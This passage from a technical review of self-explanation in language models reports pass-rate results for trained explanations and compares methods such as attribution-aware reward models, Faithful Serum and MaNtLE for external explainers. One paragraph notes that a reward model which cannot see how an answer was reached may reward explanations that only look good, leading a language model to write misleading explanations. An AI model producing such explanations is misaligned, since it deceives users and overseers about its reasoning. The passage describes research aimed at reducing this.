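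An explanation passed the test if following it reversed the model's label. These are the pass rates for the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training:

| Style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redacting it | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replacing it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

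With the smaller model included, pass rates rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training the model on correct labels instead produced no such improvement, so the gains came from the explanations.

Often, redacting any one word would not reverse the label, so rates of 20% to 30% are better than they look. On a sample of tweets, redacting the most influential word reversed the label only 30.4% of the time. The task has only two labels, so when redacting that word did not reverse the label, redacting any other single word would not have either. The trained model's 25.5% for naming such a word is therefore close to the maximum of 30.4%.

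Only training to name the influential word carried over to new tasks. A model trained this way on tweets improved by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news titles. It also got better at redacting and replacing words in tweets, which it had not practiced. The researchers suggest that the model may have gained a broader ability to explain itself. But all three styles depend on finding the same influential word, so transfer between them is not very surprising.

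It is also unclear how much the model learned about itself. Its successful explanations for tweets often named "hate", "love" or "not", and those for news named "Iraq" or "Google". These words would matter to most classifiers. A useful control would have been to train a second model on the same examples and see whether it could name the first model's influential words equally well.

Two other methods use attributions without training the model to memorise them. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira et al. address a weakness in training with a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. The reward model has no information about how the language model reached its answer, so it may give a high score to an explanation that merely looks good. When the researchers also gave the reward model an estimate of what had caused the answer, the language model wrote fewer misleading explanations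 in controlled settings. *Faithful Serum*, by Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, uses no training. It directs the model's attention towards words with high attribution scores while the model writes the explanation.

### What an external explainer could use

The redaction recipe and the reward model can both be used when the classifier and the explainer are different models. Measuring a word's influence by redacting it requires only the classifier's output probabilities. One could find the most influential word in each of thousands of tweets for InterroLang's OLID classifier and train Dolly to name it. Dolly's rationales would then depend on the classifier, because the training examples would contain information about the classifier's behavior. A reward model could also compare Dolly's rationales with the OLID classifier's scores.

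The experiments on models that report their own internal workings apply less consistently to external explainers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can describe the internal features of another, closely related model if it receives them. But the models they tested were all similar in design, and Dolly differs much more from a BERT-type classifier. Atkinson and colleagues observed accurate reports in models that had learned to make the choices themselves, which an external explainer never does.

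*MaNtLE* (2023) is an explainer built specifically for other models' predictions. Its developers could not collect true explanations for thousands of real classifiers, so they generated artificial classification tasks from known rules, such as "If fruit color is red, then apple". The explainer learned to work out these rules, including ones with "and", "or" and "not", from labeled examples. It can then explain a new classifier from many of its predictions, instead of just one, without further training. However, a neural network that classifies tweets may not follow any rule that short.

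Training an explainer may be unnecessary for a single tweet. If the tweet has 30 words, redacting each one in turn takes 30 runs of a small classifier. This measures how the classifier responds to that tweet, whereas a trained explainer would only predict the measurements.
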